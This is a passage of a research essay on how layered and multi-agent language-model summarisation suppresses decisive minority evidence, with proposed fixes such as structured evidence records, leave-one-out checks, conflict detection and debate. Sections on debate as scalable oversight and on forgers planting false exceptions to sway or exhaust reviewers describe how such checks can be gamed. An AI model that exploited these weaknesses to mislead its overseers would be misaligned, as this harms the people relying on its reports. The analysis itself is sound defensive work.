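That paper's scale has four levels: preserved, paraphrased, weakened and absent. Weakening an exception can be enough to reverse a conclusion. If one layer changes "a confirmed case of liver failure" to "a possible case", the next layer might reasonably give it a ratio of 1/38 instead of 1/10,000. The exception is still in the report, but the probability of the claim has gone from 1.4% to 79%.

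### How closely a summary resembles a vote

A lone exception is certain to disappear if every merge has at least three inputs and passes on only the majority verdict, without mistakes. In a merge of two inputs, the exception produces a tie, so whether it survives depends on the rule for ties. If that rule always favors the exception, it is certain to survive.

When merging is partly random, an exception is likely, but not certain, to be lost. Lanchier and Taylor analyse a related model in which random groups hold discussions until the whole population agrees. Each group adopts a view with a probability equal to that view's share of the group. Lanchier and Taylor prove that a view with x supporters out of N prevails with probability x/N. The same result holds in the layered example, where the liver failure has a one in ten chance of determining its group's verdict at each of three layers,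 or one in 1,000 overall.

A language model could follow a version of this rule by giving each finding space in proportion to how often it appeared. The exception would then get a tenth of its first summary, a hundredth of the next and a thousandth of the final report, which is one word in a 1,000-word report. An exception can survive several layers only if the model gives it much more space than its frequency justifies.

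There is some reason to expect the opposite. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that many summarisation systems implicitly favour majority views because they rely on how often a view appears. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, repeating a table also overrode the credibility of its source, although the models they tested are old.

But strict majority voting is too pessimistic a model of a single merge by a good language model. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 41% of the MedEvidence questions for which no single source gave the right answer. In the biology benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.26 decibans of adding two opposed results correctly. Models like these might well keep a confirmed case of liver failure when they see the original report next to nine small trials.

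At higher layers, the model has less information. The summary it receives may state that "one of ten studies reported a case" but omit how the case was confirmed and how few patients the other nine studies included. Even a model that weighed evidence perfectly would then have little except the count to base its judgment on.

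## What layered and multi-agent systems lose

A strict majority rule, applied layer after layer, always eliminates a lone exception. Language models don't have to follow that rule, so only experiments can show how much they lose. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from medical multi-agent systems, in which several copies of one model play doctors with different specialties. Each doctor answers the same question, and another copy, the synthesiser, combines their answers. In many designs, the doctors then review the result and go through another round if they still disagree.

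*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six such designs on 600 multiple-choice questions, half of them about medical images. Each design was run with four models for each type of question, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for a total of 14,400 cases. A separate auditing model checked the agents' exchanges at fixed points for ten kinds of failure.

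Multi-agent systems can suppress a correct minority view. In one case, an agent playing a radiologist correctly identified enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain). Two other agents read them as normal, and the synthesiser kept the majority's answer. The auditor found this kind of failure in 5.11% of the cases it checked for it.

### What the 5.11% is a share of

The percentage is 514 of 10,056 cases. Zhu and colleagues excluded one design that simply counts votes, and the easy cases that another design gave to a single agent. But the 10,056 still include every case in which the agents all agreed and every case in which none of them was right. Those cases have no correct minority to suppress, and Zhu and colleagues don't report in their main results how many cases did have one.

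The 5.11% doesn't show how often the synthesisers suppressed a correct minority, because we don't know how many cases had a correct minority facing a wrong majority. If there were 600 such cases, the synthesisers suppressed 86% of them, which is close to strict majority voting, but if there were 2,000, they suppressed only 26%.

Four of the designs sent every case to a team of agents. Based on the published accuracy figures, these designs gave a total of 2,585 wrong final answers, and the auditor flagged suppression in 481 of their cases. If all 481 ended in a wrong answer, suppression played a part in about 19% of the errors. The actual share may be lower, because some teams may have recovered in a later round. In most of the other errors, probably no agent had the right answer to begin with.

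The auditor also made mistakes. Medical experts checked 400 of its verdicts, covering all ten kinds of failure. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found six failures among the 200 verdicts where it had flagged nothing. If the same error rates applied to suppression, about 120 of the 514 cases would be false alarms, and the auditor would have missed about 290 others. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 5.11%.

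The teams did little to improve accuracy. A single copy of the model answered 73.7% of all the questions correctly, and the six team designs answered between 70.2% and 74.3% correctly. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of them has few correct dissenters. Ignoring dissent does more harm in a literature synthesis, because its sources contain different information.

### Deference to a job title

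The synthesisers often relied on an agent's role instead of checking the case. Zhu and colleagues call this authority bias and found it in 28.76% of the audited cases. In one, two specialists agreed about a pelvic scan, but the synthesiser chose the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology". The same model played every role, so the radiologist had no extra training. A role can still prompt a model to use relevant knowledge, but in 42.73% of cases the auditor found that agents failed to reason like the specialists they were playing.

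Authority bias appeared in 35.30% of first synthesis steps, 63.23% of second steps and 68.75% of third steps. These figures describe different sets of cases, because a case normally reaches a later round only if the agents still disagree. In one design, only 235 of 2,395 cases went beyond the first round. Disputed cases may invite more deference at any stage, so the rate could rise even if the synthesiser did not become more deferential from one round to the next.

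The same selection makes the later suppression rates more informative than the overall 5.11%. The rate was just under 4% in the first round but between 17% and 19% in the second and third, so roughly one step in six suppressed a correct minority among cases still in dispute. Even this understates how often a correct minority lost, because the rate includes disputes in which no agent was right.

Agreement could also hide a conflict. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer but justified it with incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The synthesiser dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. The tally would be three votes out of three, although the specialists' arguments could not all be right.

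On text questions, suppression rates ranged from 1.1% with Gemini 3 Flash to 7.4% with the small model Qwen3 8B. A stronger model produces fewer wrong majorities, which would lower its rate even if it handled minority answers no better. Gemini 3 Flash also did the auditing and may have judged its own outputs leniently. These models are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

Some agents did weigh the evidence. One question concerned a study of inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, in which two of 30 attempts put the tube into the oesophagus. A reviewing agent objected that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss those two failures. Zhu and colleagues cite this as an example of a review that can change the course of a discussion.

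### Minority opinions and minority findings

Models also tend to underrepresent unusual opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

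Every summarising model represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The 0.08 gap is considerable, since the best and worst of the 18 models in the main benchmark differed by at most about 0.1.

People who feel they are in a minority may not hold rare opinions. One of them wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, as many others had. The researchers therefore used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one that linked tariffs to public discussion of race. Most models also represented these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The people who felt they were in a minority and those with unusual opinions barely overlapped, so the result doesn't depend on one definition of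 a minority.

The scoring is less certain. The scoring model's ratings correlated only about 0.48 with people's, and the model may have had trouble recognising unusual opinions in a summary. The summarising models read all the opinions in one pass, so the study did not test layered systems.

A more basic reason to treat this as related evidence only is that opinions and scientific findings should be summarized differently. A summary of opinions should represent people fairly, whether or not they are right, and a tally is often what the reader needs. If 30 of 1,000 people oppose a tariff, "3% oppose it" accurately reports how common that opinion is. Scientific findings should instead get attention according to how strongly they bear on the claim.

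A system could therefore treat every source fairly and still mislead its reader. It might give a confirmed case of liver failure one thousandth of a report because it came from one source in 1,000. Telling the system to give minority findings more space would not solve this, because it would also promote weak trials and misread tables. The opinion study does support the narrower concern that models represent rare material less well, and some of that material may be decisive.

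### Losing details along a chain

An exception can also disappear without being outvoted. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts into another language and back, for up to 100 rounds. Another model then split the results into single facts and checked them against the original.

In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The story was translated repeatedly into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 was still there after all 100 rounds, so a program that checked only for its presence would have missed that its meaning had been reversed.

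Translation between English and French preserved most facts, but when each round passed through two or four other languages and used several models, only 5% to 8% of the facts in the text were still correct after ten rounds. About 4% were still correct after 100 rounds, so most of the loss came early. If the loss had continued at the rate of the first ten rounds, almost no facts would have been left by the end.

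Lowering the temperature and giving stricter instructions to preserve the original both reduced the losses. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy in the English–French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. In a smaller test, facts disappeared steadily even though the models only rephrased texts in English.

These figures can't be used as estimates for a literature synthesis. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the chains that did worst went through at least 30 translations in ten rounds, while a synthesis usually has only a few layers. On the other hand, a translator should keep everything, but a summariser has to decide what to leave out.

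That decision is especially hard when a detail's importance becomes clear only later. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect warning signs in long records of conversations and of AI agents' actions. In one example, most of the text is ordinary medical guidance, but a few late passages reveal that the user wants to fake a fever. In another, signs of recruitment near the beginning look suspicious only once later passages describe isolation and psychological harm.

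They compared two ways of condensing such records. An existing method, MAGE, keeps a fixed-size text memory and updates it at every step. Their own method, TRACE, compresses the whole record at once and gives a second model both the compressed version and the full record. As the context grew to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's score on a safety benchmark fell from about 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell from about 79% to 76%.

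Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. MAGE has to select what to keep before the rest of the record shows what was important. The first layer of a synthesis has the same problem, because a model has to summarise ten papers before it is clear which details will matter when someone compares those papers with the other 990.

Poor compression can't be the whole problem, because a model trained on the same task without a separate memory or compressed reference also missed scattered signs. It fell below 50% on the longest inputs, worse than MAGE. All the models in this test were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and 8,000 words is less than one long scientific paper. Current models may handle that length easily and still have similar trouble with hundreds of papers.

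### When structure improves a summary

Splitting up the reading can also help. When Cunningham and colleagues summarised parliamentary debates, extra layers reduced the neglect of speakers from the middle. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* provides further evidence for structure in medical summarisation. Its models summarised claims from an average of about 25 studies per topic, presented either as a plain list or sorted under headings. One model, Mistral 7B, also summarised the claims in layers that followed headings checked by experts.

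Experts then compared pairs of summaries without knowing how the models had produced them. Mistral's layered summaries won 58% of their comparisons, while its summaries of the plain list won 36%. The experts found the layered summaries clearer and easier to understand. The layered summaries were also about half as long, averaging 252 words instead of 515.

A second group of experts checked the summaries against the original abstracts, using a five-point scale.

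| Mistral 7B's input | Average length (words) | Coverage of sources | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 515 | 3.86 | 3.18 |
| Experts' headings, one pass | 301 | 3.81 | 3.27 |
| Experts' headings, in layers | 252 | 3.51 | 2.70 |

Headings alone made the summaries much shorter with little change in coverage or accuracy. Adding layers lowered both scores, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This suggests good grouping is useful and repeated rewriting may reduce coverage and accuracy. Readers might still prefer the layered version, since the one-pass summaries with experts' headings won only 37% of their comparisons. For GPT-4 and Claude 3, headings made no significant difference to overall preference, and the experiment did not test layers with either model.

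Omitting a decisive study would barely change the coverage score. The experts compared each summary with ten randomly chosen abstracts and averaged the scores. With 25 studies, the decisive one would be among those ten 40% of the time. If a summary omitted it, the score on that abstract might fall from 5 to 1, which would lower the average of the ten by 0.4. Even if every summary omitted its decisive study, average coverage would fall by only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is less than the standard error of 0.18 for the layered summaries.

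The score also gives every source equal weight. Abstracts written by human reviewers had the lowest coverage, at 3.07. This may partly reflect good judgement, because a reviewer who has weighed 25 trials does not need to mention each one.

### Planting one decisive document

None of these experiments places a decisive document in a large collection and follows it through several layers. Such a test would not be difficult. An experimenter could write 64 short reports about an invented drug, so that a model could not rely on its training data. Merging them in groups of four takes three layers (64 reports become 16 summaries, then four, then one). All 64 reports would also fit into one context window, so the same model could summarise them in a single pass for comparison. Any difference between the two results would come from the layers, since the sources would be identical.

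The collection should have three versions. In the first, one report describes a case of liver failure and explains how doctors ruled out every other cause. In the second, the report describes a possible case that nobody has confirmed. In the third, it describes another trial without liver failure. The second version is essential because a system that treats every reported harm as confirmed would get the first one right. In the first version, a good system should reject the claim that the drug never causes liver failure, and in the second it should leave that claim open.

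After each layer, the experimenter would record whether the summary still included the case, whether it had weakened the wording, and whether it still explained how doctors had confirmed the case. A reader who saw only the final report would estimate how likely the claim was to be true. If the report keeps the case but omits how it was confirmed, the reader will give it too little weight, even though a simple check for the words "liver failure" would count the system as successful.

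The number of runs matters because small differences add up over several layers. With three layers and 80% power, an experimenter would need about 155 runs of each system to distinguish one that keeps an exception 95% of the time at each layer from one that keeps it 90% of the time. These runs would take only modest computation, because only three of the 21 merges in each run involve the planted report, and the experimenter could reuse the other 18. Using several sets of background reports would guard against a result that depends on one set.

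The experimenter should also vary where the planted report appears, how dramatic its wording is and which reports share its group. A model may detect a report of liver failure among three heart studies because it stands out, but miss it among reports of mild liver problems. If the planted report disappears equally often in one pass and in three layers, the layers are not the cause, so removing them would not help.

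## How to carry decisive evidence to the final report

A layered system can send a structured record upwards with each important result, separately from the prose, to keep an exception from being reduced to a bare count. The table shows an invented record for an unconfirmed case of liver failure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "This drug never causes liver failure", for adults taking the standard dose |
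| Direction and likelihood ratio, if the report is sound | Against the claim, between 1/300 and 1/3,000 |
| Chance of a serious error | About 5%, perhaps as low as 1% or as high as 20% |
| Origin | One patient at one hospital, who also appears in a conference abstract |
| Original text | Page 4 of the case report, with the key sentence quoted |

The record needs the exact claim because one trial can be strong evidence against a ten-point benefit and almost no evidence against a three-point one. It also needs the origin of the evidence, so that software can recognise two papers about the same patient even when they enter the system in different groups. Recording the origin is safer than a blanket instruction to count each source once, which made the strongest models less accurate in tests. Finally, the record needs a pointer to the original text so that a reader can recover whatever a later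 layer loses. The pointer is needed even when the record includes a quotation, because the tools that misjudged the Spanish plume articles quoted them word for word.

The chance of error has its own field because a check can change it alone. A later layer can then update the ratio without rereading the report. The chance of error also limits how strong the evidence can be, as with the neutrino result. At a 5% chance of a flaw, changing 1/300 to 1/3,000 in the table moves the actual ratio only from 1/35 to 1/39.

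Each layer can then add up the weights of the routine results and pass on the total without rounding. It also passes on the full, unmerged record of any result that would be worth more than, say, 10 decibans if sound. Designers have to fix this threshold before anyone knows which results will matter.

When a study's design does not determine the ratio, a model can estimate it, and training on a proper scoring rule may improve those estimates. Two independent readings help catch mistakes. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for clinical guidelines in which two agents extract each study's data and software refers any mismatch to an expert. In a test on 12 sets of evidence about eye care, experts had to check 22.69% of the extraction tasks, and the final accuracy was 98.02%. All the remaining errors were missing numbers, which the software missed because it flagged only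 mismatches. Compulsory fields would help, since software can detect an empty field more easily than a missing sentence.

### Leaving out one result at a time

Evidence is decisive if removing it would change the conclusion. To find decisive items, software can leave out each result in turn and recalculate the odds:

odds without a result = odds with all results / likelihood ratio of that result

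The table applies this to the earlier example, in which nine studies each have a ratio of 1.5 and the tenth has a ratio of 1/100.

| Result left out | Odds of the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 to 1 | 28% |
| One of the nine supporting studies | 0.26 to 1 | 20% |
| The tenth study | 38 to 1 | 97% |

Only the tenth study is decisive. Removing it multiplies the claim's odds by 100, while removing any other study leaves the claim less likely than not.

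If the system has kept the ratios, checking the effect of leaving out a document takes one division. If a language model had to rewrite the report for each check, testing 1,000 documents merged ten at a time would take 3,000 extra merges, because each omission affects three merges. Rewriting also can't reveal an exception that the original merges lost, because leaving it out wouldn't change the report.

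Leaving out one result at a time can miss decisive evidence when two results support the same conclusion. Suppose a second independent study also had a ratio of 1/100. The odds would be 0.0038 to 1 with both studies, 0.38 to 1 with only one of them, and 38 to 1 with neither. Neither study would look decisive, because removing just one would leave the odds below 1. Software should therefore also leave out groups of results that share a finding or an origin.

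The software can also miss an unconfirmed exception because it allows for error in the record. In the earlier collection of 1,000 documents, a liver failure report with a 5% chance of a serious flaw left "never" the more likely claim, at 3.8 to 1, so the report would not look decisive. If the report were certainly sound, with a ratio of 1/1,000, the odds for "never" would be 0.15 to 1. The software should run a second check with each record's chance of error set to zero. If that changes the conclusion, somebody needs to read the source before the final report goes out.

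### Giving a smoking gun extra weight

Political scientists face a similar problem in process tracing, where they use documents and interviews to explain a single event. Many observations may fit an explanation loosely, while one "smoking gun", such as a memo stating the motive, supports it strongly.

In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) use a count of observations to compare two hypotheses. The first is that more than half of all the evidence a researcher could have found favours the explanation, and the second is that at most half does. If nine of twelve observations favour the explanation, the likelihood ratio is 20.67, but it falls to 2.73 if the second hypothesis is set to its most favourable value, an even split. If one of the nine is a smoking gun, the researcher can count it as ten ordinary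 observations, which makes the count 18 to 3 and raises the two ratios to 2,337 and 143.3.

In the nine-against-one example, the same formula gives a ratio of 170 in favour of the claim when each study counts once. Counting the tenth study ten times makes the count 9 to 10 and the ratio 0.70, slightly against the claim. A weight of ten is reasonable here because the tenth study carries as much evidence as 11.4 of the others. But the method still favours the side with more evidence, so it doesn't suit universal claims, where 999 agreeing trials would outweigh an exception with a weight of ten.

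One of the published studies that López and colleagues re-examined argues that Norwegian policymakers changed a social-benefits reform in 2019 to avoid a court challenge. The study depends on a single letter that states this motive. Seven observations favour the explanation and four favour its rival, which gives a ratio of 4.16, but López and colleagues require 20. Leaving out the letter lowers the ratio to 2.6. Giving the letter a weight of five raises the ratio to 25, so a critic who thinks a weight of ten is too generous could still accept the conclusion.

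Assigning a likelihood ratio to every observation by hand can produce precise numbers from little more than opinion. In López and colleagues' invented example, a researcher assigns 5 to each ordinary observation and 50 to the smoking gun, for a total ratio of 156,250. A colleague assigns 1.5 and 2 to the same evidence and gets 15.2. The record should therefore give a range for the ratio, and the final report should state whether the conclusion holds across that range.

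### Replacing the majority vote

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* tests a system that combines opinions before any model writes a summary. A model first records each film critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then finds the set of verdicts that differs least from the reviews overall, and a language model writes the summary from that set.

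GPT-4.1 rated how well the summaries preserved disagreement between critics, from 1 to 10. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) scored 1.18 when it merged the reviews while writing and 6.42 when the formula had already combined them. Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) improved only from 6.36 to 6.71. Combining the reviews first therefore helped more when the model merged them poorly on its own.

The formula would not protect an exception, though. If it simply adds up the differences for each aspect, it returns the majority verdict. When nine sources support a claim and one opposes it, "for" differs from one source and "against" differs from nine, so the formula chooses "for". A research system could still combine first and write afterwards, but it should combine weights of evidence and keep strong exceptions separate.

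Another approach is to examine the point where two lines of reasoning diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents solve a problem and software matches the steps they share. Where the agents diverge, an auditing model receives the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, and decides which side is better supported. The researchers trained the auditor not to follow the majority automatically. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer to mathematics problems when the majority was right, and when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right.

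| Method | School problems, majority right | School problems, majority wrong | Competition problems, majority right | Competition problems, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging whole answers | 89.60% | 6.70% | 83.33% | 72.73% |
| Auditing the divergence | 97.28% | 65.35% | 91.67% | 81.82% |

Auditing loses a few answers that the majority got right but recovers many that only a minority got right. Among school problems that at least one agent solved, it beats voting if the majority is wrong more than about 4% of the time. For competition problems, the threshold is about 9%. Auditing also used 45% fewer tokens than judging whole answers.

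The models in these tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and the stronger ones gained less. On school problems, auditing improved accuracy by 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points for the weakest model and by 0.4 to 0.7 for the strongest. Mathematics also suits the method because an auditor can often check a step from the text alone. In a literature review, the auditor would need the original papers. It might then find that nine trials followed patients for one month and that the liver failure occurred in the third month, in which case the sources don't conflict.

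Weighting sources by accuracy is simpler. Ai and colleagues estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree with one another, which requires no answer key. Across three datasets, weighted voting was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On 13,886 hard questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.23% to 24.79%.

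These weights reflect a model's average performance over many questions, but a decisive study may come from a team that has published only once. Like other scores based on agreement, they can also penalise a lone dissenter. The method is therefore better suited to combining several models' readings of one paper than to combining papers.

### Checking a draft for hidden conflicts

A system can also look for missing exceptions after it has written a draft. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and compares each with every source document. It flags a claim if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. In a test on 2,293 claims, 98% of its flags were correct and it found 90% of the conflicts. The comparison must use the original documents, not their summaries.

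Liu and colleagues then showed the models the detected conflicts and asked them to revise their answers to questions about common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.96%, although simply prompting it to consider the evidence carefully, without showing it the conflicts, produced nearly half of that gain. On questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 2.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. The other three models corrected 37% to 64% of their wrong answers and changed 1.6% to 3.9% of their right answers to wrong ones.

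In one case, a model correctly stated that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after seeing several documents that claimed chewing was illegal too. The software treats all documents alike, so it can show a model that a conflict exists but not which side is more reliable.

ConflictScore has two versions, which treat a lone exception differently. One measures the share of claims with any conflict, so a single contradicting document flags a claim. The other averages the share of contradicting documents. If 999 documents support a claim that something never happens and one contradicts it, the claim scores 0.001, almost as good as a claim with no conflict. A developer who optimised a system for this average would reward it for ignoring exceptions.

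### Trying to refute the draft

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that research agents should first try to refute a claim and then present the attempt along with the result. They argue that agents have made it easy to produce a favourable analysis, and therefore also easy to look for an unfavourable one.

For example, two agents received the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported 0.045 fewer points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported almost no difference (p = 0.855).

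On the same scale, the second agent's confidence interval runs from 0.050 points fewer to 0.060 points more, so it includes the first agent's estimate. Both results are compatible with the same tiny effect, but a tally would record one study for and one against. An agent that tries to refute a claim should therefore report estimates and intervals, not just whether it succeeded.

If a draft claims that a drug "never" causes liver failure, a critic could search for case reports, recheck the rejected papers and read the records that the system passed up without merging. Fa and Culjak caution that further analysis of old data can't replace new experiments. They cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis but still produced a false positive about the control of a gene.

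### Debating a single point

In a debate, the critic argues against an opponent before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes that one model summarise the evidence while another challenges any part of the summary, until the dispute narrows to a single consideration. If 1,000 documents were summarised in groups of ten, and those summaries were summarised in groups of ten again, a challenger could name one of the ten top summaries, then one of the ten below it, then a single document. The judge would only have to read the disputed passage.

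*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few bits of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the right answer. It includes a form of cross-examination in which one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes arguments so obscure that an honest opponent can't find the false step. Narrowing a dispute to one piece of evidence also works better for some claims than others. One passage can refute a claim that something never happens, but a claim about an average may depend on small biases in fifty trials, none of which would decide the matter alone.

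Recent tests support using a critic under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming and logic problems. A strong model solved each problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with judging without one. The critic could, for example, supply an input on which a program failed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a synthesis system could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

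*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which two models can change their positions. They look for the premise or step where they disagree, then either reach agreement or leave that point for the judge. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes the models are honest, and if both settle on the wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. A system that uses this method on research evidence should keep the record of an exception even after the models agree to dismiss it.

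People may gain from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates on ten little-known scientific topics. Human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The improvement is clear, but 57.6% is still not much better than a coin flip, partly because about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be due to chance.

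Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their answers. When the judges were similar, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Having somebody check the case report is therefore a safer way to find out whether a hospital ruled out hepatitis than having a panel of identical models discuss it.

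### What these methods cost

All these methods create work. A conflict detector as accurate as ConflictScore would wrongly flag about 2.3% of the claims that have no conflict, or four or five in a report with 200 such claims. Checking each of those 200 claims against 1,000 documents would take 200,000 judgements. In Lin and colleagues' guideline system, each set of evidence took 162 minutes, including about 47 minutes of experts' time. Removing the experts and the cross-checks lowered extraction accuracy from 98.02% to 85.30%.

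Including exceptions also makes a report longer. Twenty exceptions at 80 words each would add 1,600 words, and readers might miss the one that matters. The main text should therefore include only the exceptions that change the conclusion or would change it if they proved sound. The other records can go in an appendix.

Carrying exceptions upwards also makes it easier to plant a false one. Under majority voting in groups of ten, a forger needs at least 216 of 1,000 documents to control the verdict. If every striking exception reaches the final report, the forger needs only one to put a false claim in front of the reader. Having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness may not help much. When Liu and colleagues added this step before revision, one model's accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

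Each record states its chance of error, which limits the damage from a false exception, since an unconfirmed exception can leave a universal claim unsettled but can't refute it. False exceptions can still do harm, because a company may lose sales over doubt alone, and a forger could plant dozens of them to exhaust the reviewers. Checks should start with the exceptions that would change the conclusion most, and several unconfirmed reports with the same untraceable origin should count as one.

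### Rewriting "nine of ten studies agree"

For a universal claim, the report should state how rare the trials show exceptions to be and then describe the exception. Suppose nine trials with 100 patients each found no liver failure and a tenth source described one case:

> It is not yet clear whether this drug can cause liver failure. Nine trials with a total of 900 patients found no cases, which suggests a rate below about one in 300. One hospital reported liver failure in a patient who had taken the drug for three weeks. The hospital's tests ruled out viral hepatitis but not other medicines, and nobody has confirmed the case. Testing the patient's stored blood for other medicines could show whether one of them was responsible.

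For an average claim, the report should give the size of the effect and explain why some studies count for more. The nine small trials and one large trial from the earlier example could become:

> The evidence leans against a ten-point rise in recovery, but a smaller benefit is still possible. Nine trials totaling 270 patients found higher recovery with the drug. A trial with 1,800 patients found no significant difference, although it had a 99% chance of detecting a ten-point benefit. Reviewers found no serious flaw in that trial, but nobody has repeated it. A trial with about 4,350 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point benefit.

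If a later layer has room for only one sentence, that sentence should include the exception and its reliability and omit the count. The universal claim becomes "Trials found no liver failure, but one unconfirmed case leaves the question open." The average claim becomes "The largest trial found no significant benefit, although a small benefit remains possible."
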